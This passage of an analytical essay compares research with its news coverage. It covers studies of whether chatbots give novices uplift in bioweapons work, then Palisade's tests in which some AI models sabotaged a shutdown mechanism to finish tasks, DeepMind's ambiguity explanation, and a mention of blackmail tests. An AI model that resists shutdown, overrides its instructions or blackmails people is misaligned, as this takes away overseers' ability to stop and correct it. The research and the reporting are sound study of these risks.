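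Searches found no reply from OpenAI, but its researchers had already conceded part of his argument in the study. They wrote that access to the unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". They also warned that conventional statistics guard against false alarms, while in a test for catastrophic risk a missed danger could do far more harm. They still used a method that reduces false alarms by making missed dangers more likely.

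The experts' gain could be consistent with RAND's finding. OpenAI's experts used a model without safeguards, while RAND's cells often had to work around them. RAND's cells also had weeks to find information, so a chatbot may have helped them less than it would have in a few hours. OpenAI's researchers suggested that their larger sample, different scoring and shorter tasks might also explain the difference.

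Walsh criticised this study too. Participants who missed an early step in a task got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. He also thought "threat creation" was the wrong name for what OpenAI had measured, since the participants only gathered information. He argued that companies that fund tests of their own products will face suspicion of a conflict of interest, although outside researchers may lack access to unreleased models like the one the experts used.

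### One study, several headlines

OpenAI's study got wide coverage. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), published by the news site Semafor on 1 February, described it as "good news, sort of". Gizmodo summed up the company's message as "you're fine… probably!" The Edge Singapore put "little risk" in its headline. Bloomberg, which Marcus quotes, reported "at most" a slight risk. The Decoder had a neutral headline about OpenAI exploring how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons.

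DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) presented the same numbers as a reason for caution. It compared them with RAND's two reports, so its readers got all three findings in order. At least one of the reassuring stories, *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, mentioned the footnote on total accuracy, which Marcus considered the most alarming fact.

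The most misleading headline, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, was a reassuring one from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to its subheading, the study found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". This treats a difference that is not statistically significant as no difference, an error that Murphy and colleagues found in most of the psychology articles they examined. "Biothreat risk" is also too broad. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish the risk that chatbots might help people with information and planning from the risk that specialised biological tools might help create new agents. OpenAI's study tested only a chatbot.

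RAND and OpenAI announced null results on the same question within a week of each other. The searches found one news story on RAND's result and about eight on OpenAI's, counting those from Bloomberg and the Verge, whose summary Marcus reproduced. Roughly as many outlets had covered RAND's alarming interim report. Most of the stories on OpenAI's study were reassuring. A dislike of reassuring findings cannot explain why editors treated the two null results so differently.

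The more likely reason is that OpenAI made a famous product. A company testing whether its own chatbot could help terrorists is newsworthy whatever the result, while RAND had not named the chatbots it tested. OpenAI had also measured a gain, though an uncertain one, which gave reporters something to write about. Still, more than one reporter would probably have covered RAND's final report if it had come from an equally famous company.

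### Models since superseded

Both experiments tested models that are long out of date. RAND's cells used chatbots from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI's participants used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. RAND's researchers said they did not know how far their task was beyond the models' abilities, so they could not say whether the next generation would manage it. OpenAI's researchers thought future systems might give malicious people sizable help.

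OpenAI's own assessments changed in September 2024, when it rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for helping someone create a biological weapon. A writer in The Decoder complained that the media quickly reported the rating as a sign that o1 added meaningfully to the danger, when OpenAI's assessment described fairly trivial help, such as finding information in a public database faster.

By June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk level, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It later gave its ChatGPT Agent product the high rating for biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, this means the company saw a risk of meaningful help to novices. The rating is precautionary and does not require measured uplift.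 Neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested whether novices could do the physical work, a question Hong and colleagues later examined in a laboratory trial.

RAND has since published the opposite view as well. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, December 2025) argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that attackers need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. It warned that flawed assessments could create a false sense of security. In August 2026 RAND released a report with nine strategies for reducing the danger (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The title of RAND's January 2024 press release referred to "current artificial intelligence" without giving a date, so anyone who quotes that title today is applying it to models that did not exist when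 the researchers ran their tests.

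## Active Site, 2026: a laboratory trial that found no significant effect

The RAND and OpenAI studies asked people for written answers, so they could not show whether a chatbot helps with the physical work of biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of that question in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026.

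The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals should have hampered these participants less than RAND's participants.

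For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot multiply by itself. Active Site gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. They could not ask anyone for help, because the researchers blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

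Hong and colleagues also registered a single main measure before the trial began, the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks, so they avoided the argument Marcus had with OpenAI about which of many comparisons mattered.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so the P value of 0.759 is the chance that at least four of the nine finishers would come from the LLM group if the models made no difference. The result shows no sign of a benefit, but it depends on very few people. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

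The researchers chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish, far more than did. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the researchers calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

Active Site's summary gives the rates for each task.

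| Task | Internet and LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the LLM group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, that gap was significant, at 80% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is a little less trustworthy because it excludes people who dropped out, and access to an LLM may affect who drops out.

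### How one paper supports two conclusions

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model uses results on each task to sharpen the estimates for the others and allows for differences in participants' skill. The best estimate was that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that LLMs helped at all.

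The paper supports both "no significant effect" and "probably some effect" because its two analyses used different amounts of data. The main measure counted only nine successes from eight weeks of work, too few to reveal a modest benefit, while the pooled estimate used every participant's results in every task. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.79 and the pooled estimate was 1.42, but each figure lies inside the other's uncertainty interval, and neither analysis shows that the effect is zero.

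The researchers fixed the main measure in advance, so they could not have picked it to suit the data. They chose the pooled analysis afterwards, and readers have to trust its modelling, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar estimates. The pooled figure is still the better guide to the size of the effect, because it uses far more of the evidence.

Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the LLM group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people went from one step to the next, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Marcus's comparison of five tasks to five coin tosses had the same weakness. When Hong and colleagues modelled progress through the steps properly, the probability that LLMs helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

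Both analyses make a very large effect unlikely, at least for average novices using mid-2025 models. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants may have used the technology poorly, since 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might also try harder than students on hourly pay. But the work was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project.

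### Two computer-based tests with alarming results

The trial surprised many specialists because LLMs had done so well in tests on a computer. The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025 by SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety. It consists of difficult questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an online summary of the test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their fields.

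That comparison, in which o3 outscored nearly all the virologists, measured how well o3 answered questions. It did not measure uplift, because nobody in it used a model to do anything. The novices in Active Site's trial had o3 among their models, but it did not measurably help them finish the work in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, but only on tasks done at a computer. The study, a collaboration between the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, came out on 26 February 2026, eight days after the trial. It gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and on three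 of those, novices with LLMs beat experts without LLMs.

According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on Substack, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. Those rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published multiplier of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model. The study also had a weaker design than the trial. Ten people from outside the sciences did the written and multiple-choice work, switching between having LLMs and not having them, while the other 47 typically did one programming task each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, although Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for the most affected set of questions.

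Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 4.16 and 1.42, because the pooled interval from the laboratory ends at 2.62 and the interval from the computer tasks begins at 2.63. Newer technology does not explain it either, since both groups of novices used models of the same generation. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary published in March, treats the two studies as complementary evidence that LLMs are removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. On that reading, neither study covers a novice who plans an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

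Both studies also suggest that people don't get the full benefit of what LLMs can do. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the LLM group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same weeks, the internet group, who could not use LLMs, became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

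### News coverage of the three studies

TIME reported the Virology Capabilities Test as an exclusive in April 2025. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow called the discovery a "double-edged sword", since the same ability could help to prevent disease or to cause it. The story also ran in the 12 May print edition as *New Lab Partner*, with a milder subheading about AI helping to "prevent—or cause" the next pandemic. OODA Loop passed the story on to a trade readership under the original headline.

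A year later, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an investigation from the end of April, reported that AI had beaten virologists on the test and that the results "shocked the field". Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), a digest of that investigation, also included the comparison with virologists.

The New York Times gave one sentence to an unnamed "study backed by AI companies," which seems nearly certain to be the Active Site trial. At least one other large outlet covered the trial. Searches for coverage of the study by Zhang and colleagues found a newsletter item, which led with the 4.16 figure, but no news story.

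| Study | Released | Direction | News outlets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | Alarming | TIME, OODA Loop, New York Times, Newser |
| Active Site trial | 18 February 2026 | Reassuring | New York Times (one sentence), at least one other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 26 February 2026 | Alarming | None |

On average, two outlets covered each of the two alarming studies, and at least two covered the reassuring one, so the coverage ratio is about 1. One missed story would change the ratio. The few searches made found no coverage of any of the three studies in Nature, Science, STAT or the wire agencies, but such stories may well exist.

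The count does not suggest that reporters simply pick the alarming study. The study by Zhang and colleagues had a dramatic number, and Scale AI promoted it on its website as "the first study of its kind", but it received no more coverage than the trial that came out a week before it. The Virology Capabilities Test stood out partly because its makers offered the story to a famous magazine before anyone else. It was also the first of the three, and by February 2026 readers had already heard that AI could outscore biologists.

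The New York Times story gave chatbot transcripts much more space than the randomised trial. It opens with a scientist who was shaken by what a chatbot told him about planning an attack, and much of it concerns transcripts of similar conversations. Like the chats in RAND's interim report, these transcripts have no comparison group. The trial had one, but the reporters gave it only half a paragraph. The newspaper did show the transcripts to seven outside experts and print the companies' objections. Its sentence on the trial is accurate and mentions that chatbots helped novices learn some skills.

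The phrase "backed by AI companies" is fair but incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, but so did Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The paper that used the phrase gave no similar warning about the Virology Capabilities Test, although a group that exists to prevent pandemics also has an interest in how people see the danger.

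### Novices or experts

One objection to the trial is that it tested novices, while past attackers have often had training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with postgraduate degrees, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist in a US Army laboratory. Such people know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit before novices do. If so, a company that tightens its safeguards only after proof that models help novices will act too late.

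Gustavo Palacios, a virologist who doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus, told the New York Times that he worried about AI in the hands of experienced people. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can fit a model's advice into their work and check it, while novices may not notice when it is wrong. This fits OpenAI's 2024 experiment, in which experts gained more accuracy from GPT-4 than students did, though neither gain was significant after correction.

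The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a virus if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. The experts would then pose as much danger as everyone else only if each were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That could be true if a novice's chance is close to zero, so the argument depends on how close it is, which the trial tried to measure. The calculation also leaves out everyone in between, such as people with a first degree in biology.

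Testing experts is harder than testing novices. In an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors pointed out that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. He still wanted researchers to start piloting such studies now.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Many people took the trial as support for the older, reassuring claim that making a virus depends on practical skill no text can teach. Brent and McKelvey had argued against that claim seven weeks earlier, after the trial ended but before its results were public. Their evidence included a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemistry to make an explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 for help recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

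People can get accurate guidance and still fail to carry it out. Active Site's participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, and 73 of the 77 did not complete the core tasks. The extremist is a better example of what one determined person can do, but he worked with chemicals and had no chatbot, so his case provides little evidence about uplift.

The trial supports Brent and McKelvey on one point. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher or an LLM. A null result on uplift therefore does not show that the hands-on barrier is high. If a skill is easier to acquire than experts thought, an LLM has less to add, so uplift can be small while the underlying danger is larger than people assumed.

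Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make a related argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They object to using one label for skills that range from handling basic equipment, which they think a novice can learn in weeks without supervision, to diagnosing a failure nobody has documented, which takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering living things each year.

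Those students mostly have teachers, laboratories and classmates, so the numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills with help. Active Site's novices had no such help, and after eight weeks nearly a third of those with LLMs had not managed to grow cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM. This suggests that novices learn manual skills better by watching than by reading, but it also means that some "tacit" knowledge is available free online.

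### Where the models' advice went wrong

SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published the results on 6 November in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They concentrated on one part of the DNA task, choosing the right materials and method, which a person can do entirely at a computer before starting any physical work.

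In the original data, this step did not look like a problem. Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made it look as though most people had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what people used in their final attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

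Much of this happened because the models often gave wrong advice at this step. That is a problem for the view that LLMs supply the knowledge and novices lack only physical skill, because the mistakes were about knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' errors, rather than a fixed barrier of physical skill, may partly explain the small uplift.

If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate of what better advice might have done is probably too generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be "as high as" 41%. Physical skill was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

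These numbers describe only the LLM group, so they help explain the null result but don't overturn it. SecureBio also has a position in the dispute, because it helped build the Virology Capabilities Test and run the study by Zhang and colleagues. Still, the recount is based on what participants wrote down at the time, which is better evidence than a list of requested materials. The recount is unusual in making a reassuring result less reassuring, since reinterpretations usually make an alarming result less worrying.

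Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This is evidence about the models' advice, not yet about people following it. It still matters for how the trial's result should be used, because that result describes models from June to August 2025. The result appeared six months after the last session, and this explanation came more than fourteen months after that session.

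Part of that delay is hard to avoid. METR's author writes that the trial occupied four people for more than a year, cost $1.9 million, and was still running when four new leading models appeared. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running similar trials about every six months to check whether quicker computer-based tests still predict what people can do. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial.

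Repeating the trial with current models would test the prediction of greater uplift. METR's author gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret, because the first trial established how novices do without AI. If the internet group's completion rate were again near 6.6%, a trial of the same size would detect a gain that large roughly four times out of five.

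## Shutdown tests, 2025: an alarming result and a simpler explanation

The reassuring findings on biology were mostly null results. In 2025, a team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind instead reinterpreted an alarming result from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

On 24 May 2025 Palisade announced on X that some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism and continued their task. The researchers had given each model simple maths problems to request one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut down the computer. The researchers counted how often each model disabled the shutdown and kept working.

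The researchers ran the test 100 times on each model. When the instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, according to The Irish Times' *AI ‘ignored shutdown instructions’ researchers say* (2025). The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI all complied. Without that request, o3 interfered 79 times. Hindustan Times' *AI models bypassed explicit orders to shut down, say researchers* (2025) reports that codex-mini interfered 30 times, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nine times and o4-mini six times without the request.

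### Thirteen models and 100,000 trials

Palisade's researchers later ran a much larger version of the test, posting the results in September 2025 and publishing them in a journal the next year. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. With no instruction about shutdown, eight of the thirteen interfered with it at least once in 1,000 trials, according to the news site ScienceAlert. Six did so when instructed to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 allowed every shutdown in both conditions.

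The three most capable models resisted shutdown most often. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments that link shutdown to human extinction, gives rates between 88% and 95% for o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 when the instructions did not mention shutdown. Asking the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and about zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with ScienceAlert's.

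| Instruction about shutdown | How often Grok 4 interfered |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| Allow it, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

Models were consistently less obedient when the request to allow shutdown was moved to the system prompt, even though they are supposed to rank the developer's standing instructions there above anything in a user's message. Schlatter and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time in one version of the test and 2% in another, and both versions told the model to allow shutdown. A writer could therefore accurately quote either an alarming number or a reassuring one.

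### Google DeepMind's explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team posted its write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, on a forum for AI safety researchers by August 2025.

The team used a stricter measure than Palisade's. Gemini passed only if it accepted the shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem. It failed if it first tried to submit its answers early, even though it had sabotaged nothing. That is why Gemini could fail 93% of the time in this test when Palisade had found it interfering in only 9 of 100 runs.

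When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, Gemini passed 7% of 1,000 runs. When the user's message asked it to allow the shutdown, it passed 84%. The team read Gemini's reasoning in the other 16%. In every case, Gemini wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress, and in 89% it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. (Gemini itself sorted the failures for the 89% figure, and people checked a sample.) In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game assumes the warning is part of the puzzle.

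So the team rewrote the message to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini passed all 1,000 runs. It also passed all 1,000 when the team added that the shutdown would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with up to about 0.6%. The team accepts that the behaviour might return with more runs or in a different environment.

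The rewritten message set the priority and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Doing nothing counted as a failure under the strict measure, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from explaining how to comply.

Another of the team's experiments avoids this difficulty. The researchers restored the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that wanted to keep running would have had as much reason to interfere then as before, even though its maths was finished. This is the best evidence in the post against a survival drive, although the models may also have recognised that the threat was artificial.

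### The dispute over motive

Palisade had heard the objection about ambiguity after its first announcement and had tested clearer instructions, which reduced interference but did not remove it in some models. The DeepMind team ran these clearer instructions in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The two teams do not really disagree about the data, since both found that behaviour depends heavily on wording.

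In October 2025 Palisade answered its critics with an update. Models had kept interfering with shutdown after the researchers clarified the instructions, so Palisade wrote that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (CleanTechnica, 2025). Models also interfered much more often after reading that they would "never run again". That result favours a survival drive, while DeepMind's run with the threat of replacement counts against one. However, DeepMind made its threat only after settling which instruction took priority, so a weak preference for staying on, which a clear order overrides, would fit both results. The DeepMind team says that its results leave room for such a preference.

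Palisade does not favour a survival drive as the explanation either. Its researchers said in May that developers may accidentally reward models in training more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions, and in October they still thought this the most likely explanation. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, according to the introduction to *All Compute Is Food*, his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

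Researchers still disagree about how much a clear instruction settles. The DeepMind team classes the behaviour as accident risk, in which vague instructions cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended, rather than as a model pursuing its own agenda. The team did not test this explanation on Grok 4, the model with the highest rates of interference. Six of the thirteen models interfered despite an instruction to allow shutdown, and moving the instruction to the system prompt increased interference. Thorstad is therefore too generous in regarding Grok 4 as most of the problem and suggesting that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. His other objections, that Palisade studied one task and that nobody would have come to harm if the models had finished their arithmetic, are stronger.

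Some readers thought the DeepMind post had answered the wrong question. One commenter argued that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a model could repeatedly resist shutdown to complete its tasks without valuing its own existence, and the danger would be much the same. The commenter expected that developers could stop each such behaviour with an explicit instruction, but that they would not foresee all of them. Another commenter doubted that the original wording was so ambiguous, arguing that if a teacher set a quiz and told pupils to let anyone who asked take their pen, few would hide the pen.

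A DeepMind researcher replied that a model that adopts the goal in its instructions differs importantly from one that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. The first is a powerful and dangerous tool, but its users can restrain it with plain-language instructions, which the second may not follow. The disagreement is therefore about whether such instructions will keep working as models improve, and no test on a 2025 model can settle that.

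A small experiment on newer models gives some idea of how widely the remedy works. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* describes a rerun of tests by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which models had resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Repeated warnings against harming people did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A clear ranking of goals reduced it more, and worked better the more specific it was, but did not end it in every model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, with or without the ranking. Gemini 3.0 Pro misbehaved most and, like its predecessor in the shutdown test, treated the scenarios as puzzles. The exact rates are imprecise because there were only ten runs for each combination of model, scenario and goal.

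Both sides of the wider argument use the example of fetching coffee. Petr Lebedev, a spokesman for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that a robot sent for coffee will look both ways before crossing the road, because it cannot deliver the coffee if a car hits it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a person sent for coffee does not try to accumulate all the resources in the world. They are describing different degrees of the same behavior. Palisade's models did something closer to looking both ways, though against instructions.

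### A one-week replication

In December 2025 a participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, spent a week repeating both experiments on o4-mini with Palisade's code and measure. The system prompt included the instruction to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished. BlueDot reports that o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). Palisade reported 23.4% for the same model and wording. The difference could be due to chance (P is about 0.06).

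The participant then switched to DeepMind's wording, and o4-mini did not interfere once in 100 runs. That many runs cannot rule out a true rate of up to 3%, and the test covered only one model. Still, the result answers an obvious objection to the DeepMind post, that Google makes Gemini and has an interest in showing that such models are safe.

The follow-up therefore reinterprets Palisade's finding and is not a failed replication. DeepMind got strong resistance to shutdown with Palisade's original prompts, and the BlueDot participant got a rate not far from Palisade's. The follow-up gives less reason to expect models to try to preserve themselves, but about as much reason as before to expect trouble from an AI agent whose instructions conflict. The DeepMind team calls the original observation a legitimate concern.

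### Who covered what

Palisade's first announcement was in the general press within two days. Searches found eight news stories. Most of the headlines described the behaviour fairly plainly, if dramatically. Besides those in The Irish Times (26 May) and Hindustan Times, they included:

- Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*
- Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*
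- TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025), on 2 June
- *Leading AI models sometimes refuse to shut down when ordered*, by Tarita for ZME Science, on 3 June

The other two, The Independent's *AI revolt* and TRT World's *AI gone rogue?* (29 May 2025), presented it as a rebellion. The Independent's subheading claimed that o3 had acted "for its own self-preservation", but the article went on to quote Palisade's explanation about training, which does not involve self-preservation. The Irish Times, Live Science and Hindustan Times also quoted that explanation, so people who read past the headlines got a more sober account.

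The finding also appeared outside news reports. Rosenblatt's (2025) opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal on 1 June, *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, gave o3's 79 runs out of 100 before the test with an instruction to allow shutdown. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (OECD, 2025), classed the finding as an AI hazard on 25 May, the day after Palisade's thread. A second entry two days later, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (OECD, 2025), paired it with the blackmail test. Software wrote the summaries, and the OECD says they do not represent its official views.

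The October update got about as much coverage. Five headlines mentioned survival:

- TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025), on 26 October
- ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025), on the same day
- Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, which continued with a possible "survival drive"
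- The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*
- *AI models may be developing a real-life 'survival instinct' that troubles engineers*, by Lacsina for Gulf News

Three more pieces bring the total to eight: CleanTechnica's story, also published on 26 October; ScienceAlert's article on the thirteen-model study; and a Guardian report that TRT World and The Week both quote.

Searches for news of the DeepMind post found nothing.

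| Finding | Released | Form | Direction | News stories found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's first test | 24 May 2025 | Thread on X | Alarming | 8 |
| DeepMind's follow-up | By August 2025 | Forum post | Reassuring | 0 |
| Palisade's study and update | September and October 2025 | Paper and thread on X | Alarming | 8 |

The coverage ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, and it would be 8 if the searches had missed a single story. Novelty is a poor explanation for the gap, because the October update, like the DeepMind post, followed up on the May announcement and addressed whether clearer instructions would help. The DeepMind post had been public for at least two months when Live Science, The Week, TRT World and ScienceAlert published their October stories, but none of them mentioned it.

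Publicity explains more of the difference in coverage. Palisade has a spokesman and addressed the public on X, while DeepMind's researchers wrote for specialists and called their work "a brief investigation". Medical papers without a press release fared no better in the study by Bartlett and colleagues. The October count may also overstate how many outlets independently chose to cover the story, since several seem to have followed the Guardian, much as American newspapers shared one agency story about radiation in 1991.

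On 22 September 2025 Google updated its safety policy to cover models that might try to stop people from shutting them down. Axios reported the change under the headline *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Its readers learned that Google took the danger seriously, but not that Google's researchers had already found a mundane cause for the best-known example. An official policy is a more natural news story than a forum post, whether each is alarming or reassuring.

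Several reporters gave readers both explanations without DeepMind's help. Live Science's subheading asked whether the cause was a survival drive or the way models prioritise tasks, and the article reported critics' complaint that the instructions were ambiguous. But it also wrote that stricter wording had raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. ScienceAlert and the published study attribute the 97% to placing the instruction in the system prompt. The strictest wording cut the rate to 2%, so Live Science's error made clearer instructions look useless, nearly the opposite of what Palisade found. ScienceAlert, the most careful of the group, told readers that the reason "isn't 'will'" and attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the task, though it added that this might be more troubling than a survival drive.

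By the spring of 2026 the reassuring interpretation had reached larger audiences, but through coverage of other experiments. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a story about a new alarming finding, included a Google DeepMind result on later tests of scheming. The Quanta essay, published on 10 April, argued that tales of AI "survival" come from the instructions people write, and cited a test in which researchers had told a model to achieve its goal "at all cost". It mentioned neither Palisade nor the DeepMind post. Its argument fits Palisade's test less well, because Palisade asked only for answers to some easy maths problems. The essay also treats such stories as marketing by AI companies, but Palisade does not sell a chatbot.

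## Scheming and "peer preservation" tests, 2026

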